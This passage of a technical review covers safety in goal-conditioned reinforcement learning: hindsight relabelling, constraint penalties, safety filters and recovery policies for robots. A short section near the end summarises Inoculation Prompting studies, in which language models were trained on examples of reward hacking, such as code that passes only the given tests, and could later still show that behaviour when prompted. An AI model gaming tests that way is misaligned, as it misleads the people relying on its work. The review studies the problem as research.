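Judging attempts by their end state alone works better when a hazard stops the agent from reaching A. An attempt that ends in the hazard never becomes a demonstration of how to reach A. If no attempt can get through the hazard, every relabelled route to A is safe, and discounting favours the fastest.

Cao and colleagues report that constraint violations tended to impede the task in their robot-arm experiments, so a path around the obstacle also improved performance. End-state labels are also enough when every route is acceptable, as in the bit-flipping problem or an empty workspace.

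Many hazards stop only some attempts. Suppose the hazard stops the agent with probability $p$, and the agent trains in rounds, each time copying only its latest attempts with the discount weight. From one round to the next, the odds of taking the short route rather than the safe one are multiplied by

$$(1 - p) \cdot \frac{\gamma^4}{\gamma^8} = \frac{1 - p}{\gamma^4}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is about $1.52\,(1 - p)$. If the hazard never stops the agent, the short route's share grows from 50% to 60%, 70% and then 78% over three rounds. If the hazard stops three attempts in four, as the risky patch does in the maze of Schramm and colleagues, the odds shrink to 38% of their previous value each round and the short route's share falls toward zero. The break-even point is $p = 0.34$, so the short route's share still grows when the hazard stops one attempt in four.

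Without the discount, the multiplier is $1 - p$, so any route with a hazard that sometimes stops the agent becomes less likely to be chosen. The discount therefore reduces detours but also weakens the preference for dependable routes, which Ghosh and colleagues considered an advantage of GCSL.

None of this helps when the agent can cross the hazard unharmed. For example, a robot can pass through a forbidden room, or break a glass with its arm, and keep moving.

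### Leaving safety to a separate component

A safety filter can block these routes in software. At each step the task policy proposes an action, and the filter replaces it only if it is unsafe. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) searches for the safe action closest to the proposal and, if it finds none, switches to a separately trained fallback policy.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives a proof that hard safety limits during training need not lower the performance a policy can eventually reach, contrary to the usual objection that they interfere with learning. If the task policy trains in an environment where every action passes through a safety filter, and then runs with the same filter, it can reach the same long-run performance as a policy trained with the safety constraints in mind, even though it has no information about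 the filter.

*FAITH* (2026) applies a similar separation to high-dimensional systems. Its task reward has no safety term, so safety and return do not compete within one objective. The policy still adapts to the filter, because an action that triggers an intervention has different consequences from one the filter allows.

This arrangement suits hindsight relabelling. If a reliable filter runs while the agent collects its attempts, only the safe route in the grid reaches A, so final-state relabelling gives the agent no hazardous successes to learn from. Changing the goal also remains legitimate as long as the filter does not depend on the goal, because the filter then acts as part of the environment.

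A designer who adds the filter only after training loses these benefits. *Turning Safety into Competence* calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. In the grid, a policy trained without the filter has learned the short route through the hazard. If the filter makes it stand still when it proposes to step into the hazard, the state and goal do not change, so a deterministic policy proposes the same step again and never reaches the goal. If it had trained through the filter, its Q-function would have learned that this step leaves it in the same place.

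This is a serious problem for offline learning, where the agent cannot make new attempts through a filter. For this setting, Cao and colleagues train a recovery policy that learns to pursue the goal as well as reduce cost.

Old data can also undo the separation. The filter in *FAITH* learns during training, and its replay buffer keeps earlier unsafe attempts so that the filter does not forget what is dangerous, but the task policy learns only from fresh attempts. If a HER agent shared one buffer with the filter, it would relabel those old unsafe attempts as successes and train its task policy on them.

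A filter also needs its own information about what is unsafe, so leaving safety to a separate component moves the labelling work without removing it. There is still less work overall, because one filter can serve every goal. But a filter that predicts collisions will not stop an arm from wasting energy, or from causing a kind of damage the filter has no information about.

*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* recommends pairing its method, a version of GCSL that also learns from missed goals, with a runtime shield. The shield would guarantee that the agent takes no unsafe action, and the learned policy would handle reaching goals.

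### Recent methods that relabel by the end state

Work from 2025 and 2026 still builds on end-state labels. Lei and colleagues' training objective rewards the policy for a high Q-value, for copying relabelled actions, and for staying close to the actions it would take towards other goals it has visited. The objective has no cost term, and its copying term treats each relabelled action as the "good" one for the goal that the attempt reached.

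Lei and colleagues also assume that an agent can get from any state that satisfies a goal to any other state that satisfies it, and that all such states are about equally good starting points for further goals. They argue that this holds in navigation, where a robot at one location can turn to face another way, and in manipulation, where an arm can change its joint angles while its hand ends up in the same place.

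The assumption fails when damage is permanent. The box can be on the target with the glass intact or broken, and no sequence of actions can restore the broken glass. If the next request is to move the glass to a shelf, only the state with the intact glass is a useful starting point.

Matthews and colleagues allow a goal to be any reward function of the state, so a goal could include a penalty for standing in a hazard. Their Craftax benchmark uses simpler goals that the program can check from a single observation. The main results are success rates, so an agent that lost most of its health on the way to a tree would score the same as one that walked there safely.

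The method of Vélez García and colleagues could catch some of the damage while still judging attempts by their end state. If the state includes the position of the glass, the user could mark that position as part of the goal and ask for the box on the target and the glass where it was. An attempt that knocked the glass away would then no longer count as a success for that request. An attempt in which the robot crossed a forbidden room would still count as a success if it left no trace in the end state.

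*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* is the most direct about the limits of its evidence. Its section on threats to validity says that its measures do not show whether a trajectory was "efficient or safe throughout the episode". For safety-critical uses, the paper presents the method as one part of a larger system whose other parts provide the formal guarantees.

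## The case for relabelling with the whole reward

A designer who cares about broken glass and motor wear can include both in the reward, alongside the goal. The relabelling program then has to find a task that the attempt as a whole did well at, so it can't rely on the end state alone. Two papers from 2020 describe ways to do this using ideas from inverse reinforcement learning. Their methods use much more of the path than HER does, but they can still label a reckless attempt a success.

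### Inferring the task from the behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. If a robot keeps driving around a rug that lies on its shortest route, an observer may conclude that its reward includes a penalty for touching the rug.

This inference needs an assumption about how well the robot pursues its reward. Eysenbach and colleagues used a standard one, known as maximum entropy, under which an agent favours high-reward trajectories but sometimes takes worse ones. Let $\psi$ stand for a task, which can be a goal or any other setting of the reward function, and let $R_\psi(\tau)$ be the total reward that trajectory $\tau$ earns on that task. An agent pursuing $\psi$ then produces $\tau$ with probability

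$$p(\tau \mid \psi) = \frac{p_{\text{env}}(\tau)\, e^{R_\psi(\tau)}}{Z(\psi)}.$$

The factor $p_{\text{env}}(\tau)$ is the probability of the starting state times the probability of each transition that followed. If two trajectories have the same $p_{\text{env}}$, one that earns 1 point more than the other is about 2.7 times as likely. The partition function $Z(\psi)$ is the sum of $p_{\text{env}}(\tau)\, e^{R_\psi(\tau)}$ over all possible trajectories. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

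Bayes' rule turns this into the probability of each task given the trajectory, and Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the result is also the best distribution of labels:

$$q(\psi \mid \tau) \propto p(\psi)\, \exp\!\big(R_\psi(\tau) - \log Z(\psi)\big).$$

Here $q(\psi \mid \tau)$ is the probability that the program labels $\tau$ with task $\psi$, and $p(\psi)$ is how often $\psi$ comes up among the tasks the agent has to learn. The sign $\propto$ means the program divides by the total over all tasks, so the probabilities for one trajectory sum to 1. The factor $p_{\text{env}}$ cancels because it is the same for every task.

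"Best" here means that the pairs of tasks and trajectories in the data match the pairs that ideal agents would produce as closely as relabelling allows. Relabelling can keep every original label, so the best labels match at least as well as the originals. This guarantee applies only to the data as a whole, since an individual attempt may be bad at every task and still get a label.

### What the partition function corrects

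The term $\log Z(\psi)$ measures roughly how much reward a good agent can expect on task $\psi$. Subtracting it prevents easy tasks or tasks with large rewards from being assigned all the labels. Suppose the environment is deterministic, only two attempts are possible, and the two tasks are equally common.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of attempt 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Reward of attempt 2 | 5 | 3 |
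| $\log Z$ | 6.31 | 3.13 |
| Attempt 1 after subtracting $\log Z$ | −0.31 | −2.13 |
| Attempt 2 after subtracting $\log Z$ | −1.31 | −0.13 |

Both attempts look like work on the easy task if we judge them by reward alone. After the subtraction, attempt 2 gets the hard task as its label 77% of the time.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated running robot by adding a constant to the rewards of one task. Without $Z$, that task received a disproportionate share of the labels, and a policy that copied the relabelled attempts did much worse. With $Z$, the added constant made no difference. They estimated $Z$ from each training batch because a program cannot sum over every possible trajectory.

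### Final-state relabelling as a special case

HER's choice of label fits a reward that penalises only missing the goal at the last step. In the formula, such a reward makes $e^{R_\psi(\tau)}$ equal to 1 for the final state and 0 for every other goal, so $p(\psi)$ and $Z(\psi)$ do not affect the choice of label.

Eysenbach and colleagues also applied the formula to richer rewards. In one experiment, each task for a simulated walking robot was a different weighting of torso height, speed, foot position and a penalty for moving its joints. HER cannot relabel such tasks. The new method learned faster than random relabelling or no relabelling. On six goal-reaching tasks, it learned at least as fast as HER. Random relabelling also did well on these tasks when the agent made more training updates per environment step, so part of the benefit may come simply from reusing data.

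### Ranking an attempt against earlier ones

*Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) presents a similar method that does not calculate $Z$. After each attempt $\tau$, the program does the following.

1. It samples $K$ candidate tasks, $v_1, \ldots, v_K$.
2. For each candidate, it computes the total discounted reward of $\tau$ and of $N$ recent attempts $\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_N$.
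3. It calculates the share of recent attempts that $\tau$ equals or beats on that candidate:

$$\hat{P}(\tau, v_k) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[R(\tau \mid v_k) \ge R(\tau_j \mid v_k)\big].$$

4. It relabels $\tau$ with the candidate that has the highest share, recomputes every reward under that task, and stores the result next to the original.

The ranking serves the same purpose as $Z$, because adding a constant to a task's reward raises every attempt's total equally, so their order stays the same. Ties go to the task with the larger advantage, $R(\tau \mid v_k) - V(s_0, v_k)$, where $V(s_0, v_k)$ is the current policy's expected reward on that task from the starting state. A version that takes less computation skips the ranking and uses only the advantage.

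Li and colleagues tested both versions on tasks with explicit path terms. In PointReacher, a point moves around a square for 20 steps, and each step earns

$$r = w_1 \cdot 2e^{-d_g^2/0.08^2} \;-\; w_2 \lVert a \rVert \;+\; w_3 \log_{10}\!\big(0.01 + d_o^2\big),$$

where $d_g$ is the distance to the goal, $\lVert a \rVert$ is the length of the move, and $d_o$ is the distance to an obstacle. Before weighting, the goal term is worth 2 at the goal and 0.74 at a distance of 0.08. The obstacle term is −2 at the obstacle's centre and −1 at a distance of 0.3. The energy term is small by comparison, since the longest possible move costs 0.14. The task consists of the positions of the goal and the obstacle together with the three weights, which are never negative. Fetch uses the same reward for a simulated robot arm in three dimensions.

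The obstacle exists only in the reward, so the point can pass through it. These are good test cases because end-state labels fail when a hazard does not stop the agent.

Li and colleagues compared two versions of Generalized Hindsight with no relabelling, relabelling with random tasks, and HER, which replaced the goal's position but left the obstacle and the weights unchanged. Over ten runs per method, both versions learned faster and finished with more reward than all three baselines on PointReacher and Fetch.

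One PointReacher attempt shows where the extra reward can come from. The point had taken a curved path, which would be wasteful in an empty square. The ranking method put the imagined obstacle inside the curve, so the detour was the right route for the relabelled task. HER left the obstacle where it was, so the same path became a poor example.

The learning curves plot total reward, which can rise because the agent reaches more goals while passing just as close to obstacles, so the results do not show that the agents became safer. The HER baseline also kept the energy and obstacle penalties when it recomputed the reward, so its lower score comes from a worse choice of task, not from losing those penalties.

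### Why a shared cost drops out of the label

In PointReacher the obstacle penalty varies from task to task. Designers more often want one rule for all tasks, such as never breaking glass. The reward then has a goal part that depends on $\psi$ and a cost that does not:

$$R_\psi(\tau) = G_\psi(\tau) - C(\tau).$$

Putting this into the label formula, with the division written out, gives

$$q(\psi \mid \tau) = \frac{p(\psi)\, e^{G_\psi(\tau) - C(\tau) - \log Z(\psi)}}{\sum_{\psi'} p(\psi')\, e^{G_{\psi'}(\tau) - C(\tau) - \log Z(\psi')}}.$$

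The factor $e^{-C(\tau)}$ multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Two attempts with the same goal scores get the same labels, even if one broke ten glasses.

The penalty for damage still affects $Z$. If every good route to a goal crosses a hazard, a good agent can expect less reward for that goal, so $Z$ is smaller and the goal becomes a more likely label for careful and reckless attempts alike. Under a strict end-state requirement this effect disappears, because only the final state has a nonzero probability of being the label. An attempt that smashes a glass on its way to A is labelled A with certainty. HER's labels therefore also follow from a reward that penalises damage, provided that the penalty is finite and the same for every goal.

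The version of Generalized Hindsight that takes less compute behaves the same way, because $C(\tau)$ lowers the attempt's advantage on every candidate by the same amount. In the ranking version, $C(\tau)$ does not cancel exactly, but the outcome is often the same. Suppose 5 of the last 100 attempts reached A without damage and 95 missed it. If the penalty for missing the goal is larger than the penalty for the damage, an attempt that reaches A but causes damage outscores those 95. On goals it missed, it outscores hardly any, so the program labels it A.

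Both methods pick the best task for an attempt, however bad the attempt was. A method that doesn't have to relabel every attempt avoids this. *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shares a recorded step with a task only if the step's estimated value on that task is higher than is typical for the task. The estimates are deliberately low for actions that are rare in the data. A step that breaks a glass has a lower value on every task, so it may not be shared with any of them. The paper reports that this rule matched or beat earlier ways of sharing data, and that sharing all the data usually helped but sometimes made performance much worse.

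Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, proposed an explicit "failure" task. Their method labels a state with task $e$ with probability $r_e / r_{\max}$, where $r_e$ is the state's reward on that task and $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward on any task, and otherwise labels it "failure". Suppose a state with the box on A earns 1, the maximum, if the glass is intact and 0.1 if it is broken. The state with the broken glass then gets the label A only 10% of the time. This works because the broken glass is part of the state. If a robot crosses a forbidden room and leaves no trace, its end state still looks perfect. In their tests, failure labels hurt when data were scarce and helped when data were plentiful.

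### What the agent does with the label

Labelling a reckless attempt with goal A does not by itself teach a value-learning agent to repeat it. If the recomputed reward penalises the broken glass, the agent learns to prefer a better route, as in the grid example, provided that the data contain one. The protection comes entirely from learning on the recomputed reward after relabelling. If no other recorded route leads to A, the agent may still prefer the reckless one to not arriving.

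Eysenbach and colleagues also built a version that copies the relabelled attempts, with no later step in which a reward could penalise the damage. An attempt that reached A recklessly therefore becomes a demonstration of how to reach A. Their experiments could not reveal this weakness because the version copied competent demonstrations, many of them from fully trained policies.

A small change to the paper's algorithm would make attempts with higher $C(\tau)$ count for less. The algorithm divides each attempt's weight by the total over tasks, which cancels $e^{-C(\tau)}$. The paper also writes the copying objective without this division, multiplying each attempt's contribution by $e^{R_\psi(\tau) - \log Z(\psi)}$, so $e^{-C(\tau)}$ remains. In the earlier grid example, where nine attempts in ten took the hazardous shortcut, this weighting would cut the copied policy's use of the shortcut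 from 90% to about 2%.

### When the weight on safety is part of the task

A penalty can affect the label if its size differs between tasks. Suppose a robot carries drinks across a room and loses 1 point per second and $w$ points per drink spilled. The user sets $w$ to 0.2 or 2, with equal probability. The robot can rush, which takes 5 seconds and spills six drinks, or go carefully, which takes 10 seconds and spills none.

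| | $w = 0.2$ | $w = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for rushing | −6.2 | −17 |
| Reward for care | −10 | −10 |
| Probability that a good agent rushes | 97.8% | 0.1% |

The label formula assigns $w = 0.2$ to the rushed attempt in 99.9% of cases and $w = 2$ to the careful attempt in 97.9%. The rushed attempt therefore becomes an example of good work on a task where spills hardly matter.

PointReacher allows this too. Its three weights are the coordinates of a point drawn uniformly from one eighth of a sphere, so about one task in ten gives the obstacle a weight below 0.1. Relabelling can match an attempt that went through the obstacle with one of these tasks, or with a task in which the obstacle was somewhere else.

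The new label is accurate, and it can be harmless. Someone who sets $w = 2$ wants a different task, one in which the rushed attempt does not count as a success. A value-learning agent can also use the rushed attempt to learn how bad spilling is at $w = 2$, if the buffer also keeps a copy with that weight.

Copying is riskier. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues showed that a policy trained to copy relabelled attempts chooses actions in proportion to

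$$\pi(a \mid s, e) \propto Q(s, a, e)\, \beta(a \mid s),$$

where $Q$ measures how likely action $a$ is to lead to outcome $e$, and $\beta$ is how often the agent took that action across all tasks together. Suppose that 90% of past attempts rushed, and that rushing achieves a spill-free delivery with probability 0.2 against 0.9 for care. A policy asked for a spill-free delivery will still rush two times in three, because $0.2 \times 0.9$ is twice $0.9 \times 0.1$. The effect depends on how lopsided the data are. On a set of standard goal-reaching tasks, correcting for $\beta$ improved the median result by only 3%, but by 149% when the experimenters skewed the actions and by 62% when they skewed the goals.

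### Evidence from relabelled weights

Two studies from 2026 relabelled the weights on competing objectives in tasks with simulated walking and swimming robots. These tasks penalised energy use rather than unsafe behaviour, but both kinds of penalty enter the reward as negative numbers.

In *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2026) relabelled attempts both with weights near the requested ones and with weights that matched the totals achieved. Average reward across requested weights improved on four of six tasks, and rose from 323 to 1,613 on a humanoid robot.

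Their rule for matching the achieved totals, though, gives a substantial cost almost no weight in the new label, because it passes each total through a function that turns large negative numbers into nearly zero (−5 becomes 0.007). One of the filters they used against harmful relabelling also favours labels that give costs little weight. It accepts new weights only if the attempt scores at least about as well under them as under the old ones. An attempt with 10 points for speed and −6 for energy scores 2 under equal weights. It scores 8.4 if energy has a weight of 0.1, which passes, and −1.2 if energy has a weight of 0.7, which fails.

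Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, found a cruder form of this problem in the standard rule, which sets negative totals to zero before turning them into weights. On four tasks that penalize energy use, 86% to 100% of the new labels put all the weight on one objective or spread it evenly, regardless of how much energy the attempt had used, and the program gave no warning.

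Bonin and colleagues repaired the rule and tested it in 36 combinations of algorithm and task. Relabelling still hurt performance in 19 of them and improved it in one. In those 19, the relabelled agents did more than 10% worse than the unrelabelled agent on 69% of possible weights, on average. They had trained mostly on the narrow range of weights that their own attempts matched. In the same way, a robot that mostly rushes would get little practice at tasks where care matters.

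The remedy was to use labels that mixed three parts of the requested weights with one part of the achieved weights, which cut the 69% to 6% and undid the harm in 16 of the 19 cases. On a hopping-robot task, relabelling all the steps did severe damage, but relabelling half of them did none. Eysenbach and colleagues had similarly found in 2020 that relabelling every sample was often worse than relabelling none, and they settled on relabelling half. Shianifar and colleagues also left between 30% and 70% of each batch unrelabelled, which may partly explain why their results were better.

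### Labels in words

Recent work also uses language for the task label. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge which instruction a robot's failed attempt did satisfy, such as putting an object in a bowl. This instruction describes an outcome, so an attempt that knocked something over on the way could fit it as well as a clean one.

Relabelling recklessness as a request for recklessness has a closer parallel in language-model training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of bad behaviour, such as writing code that passes only the tests provided, but rewrote the prompts to ask for that behaviour. In four settings, the models kept most of the useful skills and showed less of the bad behaviour under ordinary prompts, because the rewritten prompts had tied it to a request that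 ordinary users do not make.

The separation is incomplete. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that prompts could still bring the behaviour out fairly easily. In models trained on insecure code, even the instruction "You write secure code" could trigger wider misbehaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reduced this problem by pairing a small clean subset of the training data with prompts that did not ask for the bad behaviour, but the models could still produce the behaviour when asked.

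Giving a robot a low weight on safety is equivalent to asking it for reckless behaviour. Relabelling a reckless run with a low weight is harmless if nobody can request that weight in use, the network distinguishes low weights from high ones, and enough training data remain for the high ones. A designer can also exclude low weights from the candidate tasks, in which case the run gets the lowest weight still allowed. If only one weight is allowed, the safety penalty is the same for every task and again has no effect on the label.

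## The case for keeping goal relabelling and adding constraints

A safety penalty that is the same for every task does not affect which label an attempt gets, but it can still change what the agent learns from that attempt. A designer can therefore let the program replace goals as freely as HER does, as long as each step keeps its recorded penalty. The learning algorithm then looks for the best way to reach goals while keeping the penalty within a limit.

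### What a relabelled step keeps

In this design, each relabelled step contains

$$(s_t,\ a_t,\ s_{t+1},\ g',\ r'_t,\ c_t),$$

where $r'_t$ is the reward recomputed for the new goal $g'$, and $c_t$ is the cost from the original record. If an arm breaks a glass while pushing a box to the wrong spot, the attempt becomes an example of reaching that spot, and the step that broke the glass still has a cost of 1.

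The agent can learn from every attempt, since even a reckless one shows how to get somewhere and where the damage occurs. Relabelling also provides extra training data for the cost estimate, because the agent has to predict its future cost separately for each goal. All this assumes that the cost of what the agent does doesn't depend on the goal it was given.

### Turning the limit into a penalty

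The constrained decision problem has two quantities, reward and cost, but most learning algorithms maximise a single number. The Lagrangian method combines them. It takes the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit $\kappa$, multiplies it by a number $\lambda \ge 0$, and subtracts the result from the expected reward:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - \kappa\big).$$

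Here $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the expected discounted totals of reward and cost under policy $\pi$. Both are sums over steps, so we can collect the terms for each step:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(r(s_t, a_t, g) - \lambda\, c(s_t, a_t)\big)\right] + \lambda\kappa.$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the last term is the same for every policy, so the agent only has to maximise reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. On a relabelled step, this is $r'_t - \lambda c_t$. Changing the goal changes the reward but not the cost.

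In the grid example, the short route to A takes 4 moves and passes through the hazard, and the safe route takes 8 moves. If entering the hazard has a cost of 1, the short route totals $-4 - \lambda$ and the safe route totals $-8$, without discounting. The safe route wins when

$$-8 > -4 - \lambda, \quad \text{that is, when } \lambda > 4.$$

So $\lambda$ is the number of extra moves the agent will make to avoid one unit of cost. The threshold depends on the scale of the reward. If the agent instead earns 1 for every step it spends in A, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and the hazard on the second move, the safe route scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.5.

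### How training adjusts λ

Designers rarely know the right $\lambda$ in advance, so the training program adjusts it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this as often the most practical way to train constrained policies; in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), $\lambda$ grows whenever the policy exceeds its cost budget. A standard update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - \kappa)\big),$$

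where $\hat{J}_C$ is the current estimate of expected cost and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment.

Suppose the limit in the grid is 0.5, $\eta$ is 0.1, and the agent always takes whichever route currently scores higher. It starts with $\lambda = 0$ and takes the short route, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.05 per update and reaches 4 after 80 updates. Just above 4, the agent switches to the safe route, $\lambda$ falls, and the agent switches back. It enters the hazard on about half its attempts, which is what a limit of 0.5 allows. With a limit of 0, $\lambda$ never falls, so the agent stays on the safe route once it switches.

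The rule for updating $\lambda$ affects how often the agent reaches its goal safely. For one experiment, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) raised $\lambda$ by 0.01 after an episode that violated the constraint and lowered it by 0.01 after any other episode. In the grid, this rule would send the agent through the hazard about half the time even with a limit of 0, because every safe episode lowers $\lambda$. The paper reports that the agents reached their goals safely less often in the first phase of that experiment than with its main rule.

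Real agents also take time to respond. While the policy is still learning to avoid the hazard, $\lambda$ keeps rising, and the agent can become far more cautious than the limit requires. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) reduces this overshoot with a PID controller, a standard device from control engineering. Its three terms depend on the size of the current violation, the violations accumulated so far, and whether the cost is rising or falling.

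The cost estimate can also go wrong, because a policy trained to choose actions with low estimated cost favours those whose estimates are wrongly below zero, and later updates build on the error. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), one cost estimate fell to about −800 when the true range was 0 to 100, and the agent's reward collapsed. The remedy was to prevent the estimate from going below zero.

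With relabelled data, the program should store the reward $r'_t$ and the cost $c_t$ separately and compute $r'_t - \lambda c_t$ only when it trains on the step. If it stored the difference, old steps would keep an outdated $\lambda$. It should also measure $\hat{J}_C$ for the current policy pursuing requested goals, because the average cost of relabelled attempts shows only how earlier policies behaved.

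### One penalty for many goals

A single $\lambda$ gives a unit of cost the same weight for every goal, but detours differ in length. Suppose goal B lies behind the same hazard as goal A, but going round adds 20 moves for B and only 4 for A. With $\lambda = 10$, the agent avoids the hazard on the way to A and crosses it on the way to B. If people ask for A nine times in ten, the average cost is 0.1, so the policy satisfies a limit of 0.1 even though every trip to B goes through the hazard.

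Raising $\lambda$ above 20 fixes this but can stop the agent from moving at all. Suppose the agent can reach a third goal only through the hazard, in 4 moves, and episodes last 50 steps. Standing still scores −50 and crossing scores $-4 - \lambda$, so the agent stays where it is when $\lambda$ is above 46. This is the right choice if the area is forbidden, but if the hazard is mild, the agent fails to reach a goal it should reach.

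Feng, Parimi and Williams (2025) also argue, in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning*, that a cost limit is specific to a task and that each goal is in effect a different task. They therefore tune the limit, and warn that if it is too low, training will favor reducing cost over reaching goals.

### AM-Lag

Cao and colleagues used a Lagrangian method called AM-Lag as a baseline for offline goal-reaching with obstacles. Li and Zitnik give its full name as Actionable Models with Lagrangian Constraints. Actionable Models is an offline method that learns a Q-function from relabelled attempts and keeps its estimates low for actions that are rare in the data, because the agent can't test them. It also uses goal chaining, which gives an attempt a goal from another attempt and uses the Q-function to estimate whether the agent could have continued to that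 goal.

AM-Lag adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of cost. Cao and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ with a PID controller and set the limit at an average cost of 1.5 per episode. They started $\lambda$ at 10 and recommend starting it as high as possible, so that the agent acts cautiously at first and becomes less cautious only if its cost falls below the limit.

Critics of adding cost constraints raise two objections. Maximising reward conflicts with keeping cost low, which slows training, and errors in the estimated values can keep the real cost above the limit. They consider the second problem worse in offline learning, particularly when the data contain few expert attempts. An offline agent that underestimates the cost of a shortcut will keep the wrong estimate because it cannot take the shortcut and find out, as an online agent would.

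Many offline methods add a second constraint to the limit on expected cost. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes a general form that also limits how far the new policy may depart from the one that collected the data. This keeps the agent near actions with known costs. It also keeps the agent close to the old policy's behaviour, which is a drawback if most of the recorded attempts went through the hazard.

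### Recovery-based Supervised Learning

Cao and colleagues' method, Recovery-based Supervised Learning (RbSL), avoids the conflict between reward and cost by training a goal policy to reach goals and a separate recovery policy to get out of danger. It uses a cost estimate to choose which policy acts at each step.

The goal policy learns from relabelled attempts, but the last-state filter keeps the original goal for any attempt that ends in the unsafe area. The program also adds the obstacle's position to the state, so the policy can respond to an obstacle that moves between episodes.

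This rule catches only one of the three faults of final-state relabelling, the unsafe end state. It misses a path that enters an unsafe area and leaves it again. It also misses wasteful paths, although the goal policy gives slow attempts less weight, using the weights of Yang and colleagues.

The rule leaves attempts that ended in the unsafe area in the training data under their original goals. The policy may still copy an action from them if that action has a high estimated value for reaching the goal. The training objective also has a term that favours actions with a high Q-value, scaled so that it doesn't dominate the copying term. Neither term includes the cost, so the recovery policy has to provide the protection along the path.

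#### Predicting a violation

The cost estimate follows the rule

$$Q_C(s_t, a_t, g) = c_t + (1 - c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_C(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}, g)\big],$$

where $c_t$ is 1 in the unsafe area and 0 elsewhere. The factor $1 - c_t$ stops the calculation at the first violation. If that violation is certain to happen $k$ steps from now, the estimate is $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.98$, a violation 3 steps away gives 0.94 and one 30 steps away gives 0.55. Five steps in the unsafe area count no more than one, so the estimate measures how likely and how soon a violation is, not how much harm follows.

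The paper's formula for the cost appears to contain a misprint. As printed, the cost is 1 when the position is outside the unsafe box and 0 when it is inside, which would penalise every safe step. The rest of the paper treats collisions as violations, and its best agents average less than one unit of cost per episode, which would be nearly impossible if each step outside the box cost 1. The intended cost is therefore almost certainly 1 inside the box. The box surrounds the obstacle with a small margin, and the program checks only the position of the object or the gripper, so an elbow hitting the obstacle would add no cost.

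#### Switching to the recovery policy

At each step, the goal policy acts if the estimated cost is at or below a threshold, and otherwise the recovery policy does. Cao and colleagues use the same symbol for this threshold and for the limit on average cost, which they set to 1.5. But under the rule above, the estimate can never exceed 1, so with a threshold of 1.5 the recovery policy would never act. Either the threshold they used must be lower, or the estimate must be on another scale.

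The recovery policy chooses actions according to

$$Q_r(s, a, g) - \lambda\,\big(Q_C(s, a, g) - \kappa\big),$$

where $Q_r$ estimates how well an action serves the goal. This is the Lagrangian penalty again, with $\lambda$ large enough for safety to dominate. The paper prints the formula as something to minimise, but that would select actions with a high cost and little progress, so it must mean the maximum. Including the goal lets the recovery policy steer round an obstacle towards the target, where a policy that only reduced cost might simply back away.

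The Q-function can also overestimate the value of actions that never appear in the data. To counter this, the program samples actions with high estimated values and trains their estimates towards zero, on the assumption that an unseen action leads to some other goal.

#### The recovery data and the reshaped cost

The recovery policy learns from a smaller set of attempts, those that entered the unsafe area, left it and reached the goal. The program first drops every attempt that never reached its goal, because random movements made it hard to learn safe actions. It then drops successful attempts with zero cost, which contain no escape from danger. The paper's introduction describes this step as filtering out unsafe trajectories, but its detailed procedure keeps only the successful ones that violated the constraint.

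The program then changes the cost of the last step in the unsafe area from 1 to 0, so a visit with costs 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. Without this change, every action inside the area would have an estimated cost of exactly 1, because the calculation stops at the first violation, and the estimate would not favour leaving. After the change, an action that leaves the area has a lower estimated cost than one that stays. Deeper inside, every action still has an estimate of 1, so only $Q_r$ guides the policy there.

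The reshaped cost leaves out a visit that lasts only one step. The short route in the grid has costs 0, 1, 0, 0, which the program would change to four zeros. The reshaped cost therefore suits obstacles that take several steps to cross, but it could miss a brief contact with something fragile.

Cao and colleagues report that RbSL had the highest average success rate and the lowest average cost of the five methods they compared in their own benchmark.

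### Overriding the agent while it learns

RbSL never collects new attempts, but a robot that learns by practising needs protection from the start, when its goal policy is close to random. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) provides this protection by training a safety policy in simulation beforehand. The safety policy takes no goal as input and learns to return to a safe set of states, such as a cart with its pole upright, from a wide range of starting positions.

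The goal policy then learns with HER, using the "future" strategy. Its reward doesn't include the cost, but a crash ends the episode, so the policy loses the chance to earn any later reward. When the estimated risk is too high, the safety policy takes over, and the steps of both policies go into the same replay buffer. A relabelled attempt can therefore include the safety policy's steps, and the goal policy learns from those too.

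The risk estimate has two parts. The first is the number of steps the safety policy would need to return to the safe set, averaged over the worst 10% of predicted outcomes. The second is the highest predicted value, along the path ahead, of a function $h(s)$ that is above zero only in a failed state. A sum would let safe steps offset a failure. For example, values of −0.8, −0.8 and 0.1 add up to −1.5, which looks safe, but their maximum of 0.1 shows the failure.

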